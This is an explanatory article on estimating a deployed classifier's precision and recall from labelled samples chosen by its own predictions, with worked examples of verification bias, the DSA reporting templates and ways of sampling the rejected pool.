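# Estimating a deployed classifier's precision and recall from labelled samples chosen by its own predictions

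## What is being measured, and over which items

A binary classifier is a program that predicts whether an item has some property. Online services use classifiers to find the few posts, messages and payments that break a rule, and hospitals use them to find the few scans that show a disease. Most classifiers compute a score for each item and compare it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. An item that scores at or above the threshold is flagged, meaning the classifier predicts that it is positive (has the property). Every other item is rejected, and these items make up the rejected pool.

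Operators of a deployed classifier mostly want to know its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flagged. Neither can be calculated from the classifier's scores, because the accuracy of those scores is in doubt. A person has to read each item to label it, which is slow and expensive enough that most items never get a label.

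Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) describe the setting formally in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. Developers train a classifier and check it on a test set of labelled items kept out of training. Once deployed, it classifies a stream of items whose true labels are unknown and whose makeup may change over time. At regular intervals, the operator takes a batch of N items and pays for labels on a much smaller number, n. Errors are usually rare. On one company data set of 342,035 items, the classifier erred on 0.44%, so a reviewer who picked items at random would read more than 200 on average to find one error.

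### The four counts and the metrics built from them

Take an invented chat service with 1,000,000 conversations. Its classifier flags 10,000 of them, 8,000 correctly, and rejects 990,000, of which 3,960 are in truth positive. These 3,960 are the missed positives, or false negatives. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible combinations of prediction and truth:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
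|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 (true positives) | 2,000 (false positives) | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 3,960 (false negatives) | 986,040 (true negatives) | 990,000 |
| Total | 11,960 | 988,040 | 1,000,000 |

All the common metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly positive | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
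| Recall | share of truly positive items that the classifier flagged | 8,000 / 11,960 | 66.9% |
| Specificity | share of truly negative items that the classifier rejected | 986,040 / 988,040 | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | share of all items that the classifier put in the right group | 994,040 / 1,000,000 | 99.4% |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are truly positive | 11,960 / 1,000,000 | 1.2% |
| False omission rate | share of rejected items that are truly positive | 3,960 / 990,000 | 0.4% |

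The names of these measures vary between fields. Medicine calls recall sensitivity, and lawyers who review documents call the false omission rate elusion. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses "false negative rate" for the false omission rate, but the term more often means the share of positives that the classifier missed. In the example, the false omission rate is 0.4% and the share of positives missed is 33.1%, so a reader who confused the two would think the classifier missed only 0.4% of positives.

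With a false omission rate of 0.4%, the rejected pool contains a third of all positives, because it is 99 times as large as the flagged pool. The same rate would be negligible if the two pools were of similar size. Estimating precision requires labels from the flagged pool only, but estimating recall also requires labels from the rejected pool, which are hard to get.

Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 98.8% accurate, because it would be right about every negative conversation. If the example's classifier lost half of its true positives, its recall would drop from 66.9% to 33.4%, but its accuracy would drop only from 99.4% to 99.0%, which few people would notice on a dashboard. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments that had nearly 95% accuracy and caught 33% of the toxic comments.

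A test set measures a classifier's precision and recall only on the items it contains. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the example's classifier would have a precision of 99.7%, with the same recall and specificity that yield 80% on live traffic, because live traffic has far more negatives per positive. A test set that does match the traffic will match it only for a while. If prevalence fell by half, with recall and specificity unchanged, the classifier would find 4,000 true positives and still raise about 2,000 false alarms, so precision would fall to 66.5%. Recall and specificity can also change, for instance when users adopt new slang or when rule-breakers learn which phrases trigger the filter. Measuring these changes fully requires labels on current items.

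### Samples with known chances

In a probability sample, the items for people to label are drawn at random, and each item's chance of selection is fixed beforehand. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's notation, the sampling design is a probability distribution over all subsets of n items in the batch. The inclusion probability πᵢ is the chance that the drawn subset contains item i, and it must be above zero for every item. The sampling weight, 1/πᵢ, is the number of population items that labelled item i represents.

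Suppose the operator draws 500 of the flagged conversations at random and 500 of the rejected ones. Each flagged conversation then has an inclusion probability of 500/10,000, or 0.05, and a weight of 20. Each rejected conversation has an inclusion probability of about 0.0005 and a weight of 1,980. A naive estimate gives all 1,000 labelled conversations equal weight, even though each rejected one represents 99 times as many conversations as each flagged one. The naive estimate of recall would typically be above 99%. The operator can correct for unequal inclusion probabilities if they are known, but weighting cannot account for items that had no chance of selection, because no labelled item represents them.

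The simplest design gives every item the same chance of being labelled. A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations from the example would contain about 12 positives, of which the classifier would have flagged roughly eight and missed four. It would contain about ten flagged conversations, so the precision estimate would be based on about ten labels. Around one such sample in fifty would contain no missed positives, and its recall estimate would be 100%. To expect 100 missed positives, the operator would have to label about 25,000 conversations. Operators therefore use the classifier's output to decide what to label, which is why the weights matter.

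### Decisions to settle before sampling

The weights make the labelled items represent a list of items, and the estimate describes whatever is on that list. The target population is the full set of items, in a stated period, that the estimate is meant to describe. Several of the choices that define this population can change the result by more than any sampling error, though most of them look like clerical details.

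The period is the first thing to define, because an average over six months can hide a bad week. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives on its platforms "during a very brief period" of the last quarter of 2025. A sample from those days would have given a very different precision from a sample of the whole quarter, and both estimates would have been correct for the populations they were drawn from.

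Precision and recall also depend on the unit being counted. A forty-message conversation containing one threat is one positive if the unit is the conversation, but one positive and thirty-nine negatives if the unit is the message. If the classifier scores messages and the service flags a conversation whenever any message passes the threshold, the classifier can flag a harmless message, miss the threat and still be credited with a true positive at the conversation level. Official statistics have the same problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which prescribes forms for platforms' public reports on content moderation, gives the example of a provider that receives two notices from users, one listing ten items and the other listing one. The provider must enter two notices in one column and eleven items in another.

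Items can count equally or in proportion to their views. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as the share of all views of content that fall on content violating its rules. It had argued in *Hard Questions* (2018) that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in thirty minutes. Suppose the example's items were public posts, and that each correctly flagged post drew 10 views before its removal while each missed post drew 100. Recall would be 66.9% by posts but 16.8% by views (80,000 of 476,000). Part of that gap arises because a removed post gathers no further views, so recall weighted by views depends on the speed of enforcement as well as the quality of the predictions.

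An error rate also depends on its denominator. The 2,000 false positives in the example are 0.2% of all conversations but 20% of the flagged ones. Meta stated in its H1 2026 reports that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A mistake rate over all content is compatible with almost any precision, as long as the classifier flags little.

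The definition of a positive should be written down before labelling starts, in enough detail that two labellers would mostly agree. For example, "illegal" and "against our terms of service" cover different sets of posts. Labellers can also start to apply an unchanged rule differently. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed the apparent increase to reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. If Meta had also changed its classifier that quarter, separating the two effects would have required relabelling old items.

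The estimate also applies only to one model version at one threshold. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, and if the operator changes it partway through the period, the flagged pool will mix the output of two different classifiers. A precision measure may also cover more than the classifier. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision over content the company acted on, and the measure includes decisions by human reviewers as well as automated systems. If reviewers check flags and discard the wrong ones before anything is removed, the removals will have higher precision than the flags.

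All of this requires the operator to log, at the moment of each decision, the item's score, the model version, the threshold and the action taken. Running the current model over last month's items is no substitute, because its flags may differ from the ones users experienced. The operator can later get the inclusion probabilities from the same log whenever scores or flags guided the sampling.

Some items are missing from the list even though nobody chose to exclude them. Users delete posts, and services erase the posts they remove. If a service also restores posts after successful appeals, the flagged items that remain for labelling will include a disproportionate share of the classifier's mistakes. Systems also skip items because of timeouts, unsupported languages or oversized files. Suppose the invented service had another 50,000 conversations that its classifier never scored, and that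 2% of them were positive. Recall over everything that users wrote would then be 61.7% instead of 66.9%, and no sample of the scored conversations, however large, would reveal the difference.

Lists built from viewing records are also incomplete. According to TikTok's report for the last quarter of 2023, automated review took place while a new upload was visible only to its uploader, so a list of what other users saw would omit anything removed at that stage. A careful operator freezes the list, keeps copies of the content where the law allows, and counts what is missing. The operator also needs to decide explicitly how to treat unscored items, because it makes no difference to someone harmed by a message whether the classifier never scored it or scored it and failed to flag it.

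### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must do so every six months and for each official language. The article does not specify a metric, a set of items or a standard of truth, and Wei and colleagues warned that each provider could therefore choose the figure most favourable to itself.

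The early reports defined accuracy differently, even within one company. The *DSA Transparency report September 2023* defined it as the share of appealed videos and ads that TikTok did not reinstate, and reported about 94%. For the next quarter, TikTok used the share of videos and ads for which the original enforcement decision was "upheld or maintained", and reported 98.6%. Both figures cover only items on which TikTok had acted, so neither gives any information about missed positives.

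Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall in two steps. They first turn to a related law, the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy" without defining it. According to a footnote in the expert guidelines that inspired that law, accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications, and false positives, false negatives or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) could be used instead. This is weak evidence, because a footnote in the background material for a different law can show at most that the word need not have its literal meaning. The second step is stronger and relies on two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Each false positive restricts someone's freedom of expression, and each false negative leaves up content that may violate someone's right to non-discrimination. Precision and recall express these two kinds of failure as rates, whereas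 a single summary such as accuracy or F1 would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so they conclude that the labelling needed to estimate recall must not become excessive.

The European Commission's final reporting templates, in use since 1 July 2025, require accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", in separate rows for each type of moderation system. The preparatory draft would have required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". Providers must also describe how they calculated the figures and what inputs they used. A separate field is for a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of all views that go to illegal or rule-breaking content. These duties now also apply to the chatbot ChatGPT because the Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, according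 to the Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026).

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, of the Oxford Internet Institute, called the accuracy information published so far under Article 15 "essentially meaningless" and objected that the templates did not address how metrics are defined. The objection is only half right, because the templates do name precision and recall, but they leave the provider to choose and describe the items used to compute them.

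Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures under the new templates, for the second half of 2025. Some platforms gave breakdowns by country where the rules required languages. The figures have a deeper problem, which simple arithmetic brings out. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all describe one set of items, they determine the prevalence in that set. With prevalence p, missed positives make up p(1 − R) of all items and false positives make up pR(1 − P)/P. Together these are all the errors, 1 − A, and therefore

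p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

The formula gives the correct 1.2% for the invented chat service. The last column below shows its results for the platforms' figures, as Trujillo and colleagues list them.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chat service | 99.4% | 80% | 66.9% | 1.2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
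| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

TikTok probably measured its classifiers on items already under suspicion, since 96% of all uploads cannot plausibly break its rules. If so, the recall of 93.8% doesn't show how much the classifiers missed among other items. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items. The company may have averaged them over several systems or countries. Other companies in the table may have done the same, in which case the prevalence implied by their figures is only a rough indication.

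YouTube's figures, an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, fit a population with rare positives and are close to those of a classifier that flags nothing. The low recall does not necessarily mean that YouTube's classifiers miss nearly everything, because the templates cover automatic removals. A classifier that sent most of what it found to human reviewers and removed little itself would produce the same recall.

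## How selecting by the model's output distorts each metric

An operator who uses the classifier's predictions to choose what people label can end up with a set of items as rich in positives as TikTok's, without meaning to mislead anyone. Choosing items this way changes their mix, so any metric that depends on the mix will be wrong for the traffic as a whole.

### The naive estimates from a matched sample

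In the invented chat service example, the labellers review the random sample of 500 flagged and 500 rejected conversations. On average, they will find 400 true positives and 100 false positives among the flagged conversations, and 2 missed positives and 498 true negatives among the rejected ones. The table compares the naive estimates from these 1,000 labels with the true values.

| Metric | Calculation from the sample | Naive estimate | True value |
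|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 400 / 500 | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate | 2 / 500 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 400 / 402 | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| Specificity | 498 / 598 | 83.3% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 898 / 1,000 | 89.8% | 99.4% |
| F1 score | 800 / 902 | 88.7% | 72.9% |
| Prevalence | 402 / 1,000 | 40.2% | 1.2% |

The classifier misses a third of the positives and wrongly flags about one negative conversation in 500, but an operator who trusted the naive estimates would think that it catches nearly every positive and wrongly flags one in six negatives. The operator might then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, believing that recall was high enough to allow it, and the classifier would miss even more positives.

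Labelling more items in the same proportions reduces the random error in the naive recall estimate but does not remove its bias. If the operator labelled all 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 random rejected ones, the labellers would find 8,000 true positives and about 40 false negatives, and the naive recall would again be 99.5%.

### Why precision survives and recall does not

Let T be the prediction for an item (1 if flagged, 0 if rejected), Y its true class (1 if positive) and S = 1 if somebody labels it. If the chance of a label depends only on the prediction, then P(S = 1 | T, Y) = P(S = 1 | T), and Bayes' rule gives

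Let T be the model's output, Y = 1 mean that an item's true label is positive, and S = 1 mean that the item was selected for labelling. If selection depends only on T, the probability that an item with a given output is positive is the same among selected items as among all items: P(Y = 1 | T, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | T) × P(S = 1 | T, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | T) = P(Y = 1 | T).

The left side is the share of positives among labelled items with a given prediction, and the right side is the same share among all items with that prediction. This share is the precision for flagged items and the false omission rate for rejected items. Each of these two metrics uses items from only one pool, and a random sample represents its pool whether it contains half of the pool's items or a thousandth of them.

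Recall combines the pools. Its denominator adds the true positives, of which the operator labelled 5%, to the missed positives, of which the operator labelled about 0.05%. Specificity has the same problem with the negatives. Accuracy and prevalence are averages over the two pools. If s is the share of items that the classifier flagged, then

prevalence = s × precision + (1 − s) × false omission rate

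accuracy = s × precision + (1 − s) × (1 − false omission rate).

s is 1% in the traffic but 50% in the matched sample, because the operator chose to label equal numbers. The naive prevalence of 40.2% therefore mostly reflects that choice. The F1 score is wrong because it is calculated partly from recall.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a medical example. A screening test has a sensitivity, or recall, of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of the 1,000 people screened have the disease. Doctors perform the definitive examination on all 170 people who test positive and on 83 of the 830 who test negative. Among the people examined, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, is 47% both among the people examined and among all 1,000. The share of negative results that are correct is 98% in both groups.

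Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated this kind of review for algorithms that search health records for patients with a disease. Each simulated cohort had 3,000 patients, of whom 5%, 10% or 20% had the disease. The review covered every flagged patient and between 150 and 400 of the rest. Averaged over 162 scenarios, the naive analysis overstated recall by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1 points and accuracy by 21.6. Precision was exactly right because every flagged patient was reviewed.

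Precision estimated from labelled flags is unbiased only if every flagged item has the same chance of being labelled. Reviewers who start at the top of a list sorted by score break this condition and usually overestimate precision, because flags with higher scores are usually more often correct. Suppose 96% of the 5,000 highest-scored flags in the example are correct, but only 64% of the other 5,000. Precision over all flags is 80%, but an operator who labelled 500 flags from the upper half would report about 96%. An operator who labelled only borderline flags would underestimate precision. The same condition applies in medicine, according to de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive check, but not when other information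 about the patient also influences that decision.

### The odds rule

The size of the error in recall follows from a simple rule. Let f₁ be the fraction of flagged items that people label, and f₀ the fraction of rejected items. On average, the labelled set contains f₁ × TP true positives and f₀ × FN missed positives, where TP and FN are the numbers in the population. The odds of recall are the number of positives caught for each one missed, TP/FN, and so

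naive odds of recall = (f₁ / f₀) × true odds of recall.

In the matched sample, the fraction of predicted positives labelled (f₁) is 0.05 and the fraction of predicted negatives labelled (f₀) is about 0.000505, a ratio of 99. The true odds of recall, true positives to false negatives, are 8,000/3,960, or about 2.02. The sampling multiplies these odds by 99, giving naive odds of 200 to 1 and a naive recall of 200/201, or 99.5%. It divides the odds of specificity by 99, from 493 to 4.98, giving a naive specificity of 83.3%. In Alonzo's example the ratio is 10, and the odds of sensitivity rise from 4 to 40. There is no distortion when the two fractions are equal, and an operator who knows both can use their ratio to undo it.

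Less extreme selection can also inflate recall. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a hospital study of a test for hidden blood in stool, 71% of the patients who tested positive had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those who tested negative. If only the test result had influenced who was examined, that ratio of 2.4 would make a true recall of 50% appear as 71%.

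In a matched sample, the ratio equals the size of the rejected pool divided by that of the flagged pool, so the distortion is worst for classifiers that flag very few items. The next table keeps the example's 8,000 true positives and varies the number of missed positives.

| True recall | Missed positives in the rejected pool | Expected number among 500 rejected items | Naive recall |
|---|---|---|---|
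| 90% | 889 | 0.4 | 99.9% |
| 66.9% | 3,960 | 2 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 8,000 | 4 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 72,000 | 36 | 91.7% |
| 1% | 792,000 | 400 | 50% |

The naive recall estimate is too high, and it may also fail to reveal a large decline in true recall. A fall from 90% to 50% would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point, and chance variation in a sample of this size could easily hide a change that small.

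Comparisons between classifiers are even less safe, because each classifier has its own ratio. For a matched sample, the rule simplifies to

naive recall = precision / (precision + false omission rate).

Naive recall depends strongly on precision, which is not part of the definition of recall. Suppose a second classifier flags 100,000 of the conversations, 10,000 of them correctly, and misses 1,960 positives. Its true recall is 83.6%, well above the first classifier's 66.9%. However, its precision is 10% and its false omission rate is 0.22%. Its naive recall from its own matched sample would therefore be 97.9%, below the first classifier's 99.5%, so the naive figures would rank the two classifiers in the wrong order.

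### Sets balanced by true class

Developers often test classifiers on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Selection then depends on the true class, so the earlier argument applies with the true and predicted classes swapped. Recall uses only positives and specificity uses only negatives, so a random sample of each class estimates both correctly. Precision and the false omission rate combine the two classes, so the equal split distorts them.

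With 500 random positives and 500 random negatives from the invented service, the classifier would flag about 334 of the positives and one of the negatives, which gives the correct recall but the inflated precision of 99.7% noted earlier. The false omission rate would be 24.9% instead of 0.4%, since about 166 of the 665 rejected items would be positives. The positives' sampling fraction is about 83 times that of the negatives, so, by a counterpart of the odds rule, the odds of precision rise by the same factor, from 4 to about 330.

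*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains both kinds of sampling to emergency doctors and discusses a study that reported a misleading precision. The study compared 63 patients who had an abscess near the spine with 126 emergency patients who had spine pain but no abscess. Five of the abscess patients and one of the others had the "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and neurological deficit, so the study reported a precision of 5/6, or 83.3%. That figure would hold only if a third of patients with spine pain had an abscess, a proportion that came from choosing two controls for each case. If the real proportion were 1%, the same data would imply a precision of about 9%.

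Precision can vary widely with the share of positives, even for a good detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. The same formula gives 98.9% if half of all interactions are attacks, as in a balanced test, and 8.3% if one in a thousand is. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well scores separate positives from negatives, would be the same in all three cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) relates precision's dependence on prevalence to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging how likely something is without considering how common it is.

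Testing at the right prevalence may not be enough to estimate precision accurately. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a classifier that detects internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean's surface, in satellite radar images. Its precision was 92.7% on a test set with the share of positives expected in operation, but 79.4% in the field. The expected share was only an estimate, and even when the share is right, the negatives in a test set can be easier to classify than those in the field.

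A balanced set gives the right recall only if its positives are a random sample of all positives. An operator cannot draw such a sample from live traffic without already knowing the labels, so in practice the positives are cases that have already been found. If the same classifier found all of them, its recall on the set will be 100%, however many other positives it misses. Kohn and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine, where studies that recruit patients with severe disease and very healthy controls overstate both sensitivity and specificity.

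### Why flagged labels alone cannot bound recall

Tang and colleagues report that researchers who validate health-record algorithms sometimes review none of the patients the algorithm rejected. Such a review measures precision well, but recall could be almost anything. The table shows two possible scenarios for the invented chat service.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and truly positive | 8,000 | 8,000 |
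| Flagged but negative | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rejected but truly positive | 80 | 72,000 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 99.0% | 10% |

An operator who labelled every flagged conversation would have the same texts, scores and 10,000 labels in both worlds, and so could not work out from those data which world they were in.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this. Their result covers any procedure that computes an upper bound on the missed mass (the share of all items that are positive but rejected) from the classifier's predictions, unlimited unlabelled data and labels from only the flagged pool. If the bound is valid with a probability of at least 1 − δ (95%, say) whichever items are truly positive, then with at least the same probability it is no smaller than the rejected pool's share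 of all items.

The proof takes any assignment of true labels and constructs a second one that keeps the labels of the flagged items but makes every rejected item positive. The procedure receives the same information in both cases, so its bounds have the same distribution. Under the second assignment, the missed mass is the whole rejected pool, so a valid bound must be at least that large with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound must therefore be that large just as often under the first assignment, even if the classifier missed nothing.

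In the invented service, the classifier rejects 990,000 conversations, 99% of the total. If the operator labels all 10,000 flagged conversations and finds 8,000 positives, the rejected conversations could still all be positive. The operator can therefore guarantee only that recall is at least 8,000/998,000, or 0.8%.

Nobody believes that every rejected conversation is positive, and the theorem does not exclude bounds that rest on further assumptions. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, their sum over the rejected pool would be a good estimate of the number of missed positives. Tang and colleagues use predicted probabilities in this way, but only to plan how many charts to review, and they base the estimate itself on the reviewed charts. If an independent study had established the prevalence, the operator could estimate recall by dividing the 8,000 true positives by the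 total number of positives. Both methods rely on an assumption about the rejected pool that labelling more flagged conversations cannot confirm. In the first method, the assumption is that the scores of the classifier under test are accurate there.

The missed items can also matter more than the errors that a precision check finds. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job postings as remote or not for a statistical analysis of pay. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled remote would find almost all of the labels correct, and removing the few false positives changes the estimated pay difference by less than about 1%. The remote postings that the model missed are a larger problem. They end up in the comparison group, so reading the postings labelled remote would not reveal them.

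### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers described this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. The definitive check for a disease is often an operation, a biopsy or an invasive scan, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients who test positive on something simpler. Alonzo reports that Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting error work-up bias in 1978, and that Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in a 1983 paper that also gave a way to correct for it.

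Doctors often have good reasons for checking only some patients. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a whole-body scan for the spread of cancer. A surgeon can take tissue from a spot the scan highlighted, but would not know where to cut after a clear scan. Doctors also consider angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, too risky to be ethical for patients who are unlikely to have a blocked artery in the lung. In a prostate cancer study, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy did not have one, for unknown reasons.

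Alonzo reanalyses a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, all of whom had a cardiac stress test. Only 78 had the definitive examination, 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The naive estimates, which use only those 78 patients, were 74.1% for sensitivity and 65.0% for specificity. After correction with the method of Begg and Greenes, sensitivity was 24.0% and specificity 94.4%, so the test may have missed about three-quarters of the cases. The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was examined. Even without that assumption, the naive sensitivity and specificity cannot both be right, because no distribution of disease among the 409 unexamined patients would produce both values.

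Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children in the study had their appendix removed, and surgeons seldom operated on children without that pain. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. These rates make it look useless as a sign, but they mainly reflect how surgeons chose whom to operate on.

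Researchers have often overlooked the bias. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, collects four surveys of published studies. The first found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found it in at least a third of 54 paediatric studies. The other two found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease and in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) examined four radiology journals from late 2006 to 2009. Of 776 articles that reported sensitivity or specificity, 211 (27%) had potential verification bias, and only 17.1% of those acknowledged it. The surveys covered different kinds of study, so they do not show whether practice improved.

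Some recent studies report the problem and correct for it. The study of hidden blood in stool gave the percentages of patients examined and compared corrected and uncorrected results. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, researchers screened children for rheumatic heart disease, then gave the definitive heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of the others. They used a statistical model to fill in the missing diagnoses.

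Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem under the name "selective labels", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) notes that the same accuracy measures are also used to evaluate machine-learning predictions. An operator who samples each pool at random has an advantage over most medical researchers who correct for this bias, because the operator sets the chances of selection. The researchers usually have to infer them from doctors' decisions, which may depend on unrecorded symptoms.

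## Which rejected items to label: random, matched or near the threshold

Estimating recall requires labels from the rejected pool, so the operator has to decide which rejected items to label. Suppose the invented chat service labels 10,000 of its 990,000 rejected conversations and assumes that the rest contain the same share of missed positives. The table gives the average result for four ways of choosing the 10,000. The results in the last three rows depend on where the missed positives are, and are based on assumed patterns that a real service could easily have.

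| Rejected conversations labelled | Missed positives found | Share of the sample | Recall if that share held for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 0.4% | 66.9% |
| Matched to the flagged ones by language | 24 | 0.24% | 77.1% |
| Matched to the flagged ones by user | 200 | 2% | 28.8% |
| Just below the threshold | 600 | 6% | 11.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Only the random sample gives the true recall without further information. The operator can correct the estimate from the language-matched sample, but needs further information to do so. The other two samples leave out most of the pool, and no correction can make up for the missing items.

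### Random samples

A simple random sample of rejected items gives an unbiased estimate of the false omission rate, regardless of why the classifier makes mistakes or how unreliable its scores are. Tang and colleagues use it as the basic design for their chart reviews. In a random sample of 10,000 of the chat service's rejected conversations, each conversation has a weight of 99, so 40 missed positives in the sample represent 3,960 in the pool.

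The operator needs to keep the list of rejected items, its length, the number drawn and the outcome for every item drawn, including those that labellers could not open or could not decide on. If labellers replace awkward items with easier ones, the sample is no longer random. Recording the random seed lets someone else repeat the draw and check for replacements.

The drawback is that it takes many labels to find any errors. Two reviewers for *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) read 5,000 conversations that an automated checker had not marked as doubtful, and found 11 labelling errors. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health chatbot, combined a random sample with a method that needs fewer labels to find failures. Psychologists reviewed sessions that a language model acting as a judge had flagged for suicide or self-harm risk but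 the product's own safety classifier had not. This gave a count of confirmed failures, but only among the sessions the judge had flagged. Clinicians therefore also reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random, without regard to either system's flags, which gave an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the share of all conversations with an undetected failure. Even a bound this small can allow low recall. On the invented service, 0.5% of all conversations would be 5,000 missed positives, and with 8,000 true positives, recall would be only 61.5%.

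The result of a sound random sample can still be easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Annotators checked a random 361 of the 34,987 posts that the model had rejected and found 6 missed disclosures, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 1.7%. That figure is a false omission rate, and it implies about 580 missed disclosures among all the rejected posts. The annotators measured a precision of 77.2%. At that precision, 580 misses would mean a recall of 57% if the model had flagged 1,000 posts and 93% if it had flagged 10,000. The numbers of flagged and rejected items therefore belong in the report alongside the rates.

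Some operators label as many random rejected items as flagged ones. This distorts the recall estimate only if they ignore the weights, but there is no reason to match the numbers when estimating recall. Equal samples suit studies that compare the averages of two groups. To estimate recall, the operator needs a rejected sample that contains enough missed positives, and the number of flagged items has little to do with how large that sample should be. If the operator raised the threshold and the classifier flagged half as many conversations, the rule would halve the rejected sample even though the rejected pool would contain more missed positives than before.

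### Matching on language, user or date

Matching selects rejected items that resemble the flagged ones. For each flagged conversation, the operator labels a rejected one in the same language. This is meant to make the comparison fair, but it gives the sample the flagged pool's mix of languages, while the missed positives are in the rejected pool, which has a different mix.

Suppose 90% of the flagged conversations are in English but only 50% of the rejected ones are. The classifier works better in English, with a false omission rate of 0.2%, against 0.6% in other languages. A matched sample of 10,000 has these average contents:

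| | English | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected pool | 495,000 | 495,000 | 990,000 |
| Missed positives in the pool | 990 | 2,970 | 3,960 |
| Matched sample | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed positives in the sample | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Weight of each labelled conversation | 55 | 495 | |
| Missed positives, weighted | 990 | 2,970 | 3,960 |

The sample's false omission rate is 24/10,000, or 0.24%. An operator who knows that the naive recall is wrong might scale this rate by the size of the pool and get 2,376 missed positives and a recall of 77.1%. Scaling by pool size corrects for the unequal numbers of flagged and rejected items, but it does nothing about the languages. In general, if group g makes up a share q of the flagged items and p of the rejected pool, and has a false omission rate r, then

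matched rate − true rate = Σ (q − p) × r, summed over the groups.

Here the error is 0.4 × 0.2% − 0.4 × 0.6%, or −0.16 percentage points. The error is zero if both pools have the same mix or if the classifier misses positives equally often in every group. Operators usually match on a feature because they suspect that the mix differs between the pools and that the classifier misses positives more often in some groups than in others.

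Weighting within each language fixes this problem, as in the last two rows of the table. It requires the number of rejected conversations in each language, so the operator must record the language of every rejected conversation, not just the labelled ones. The sample within each language must also be random.

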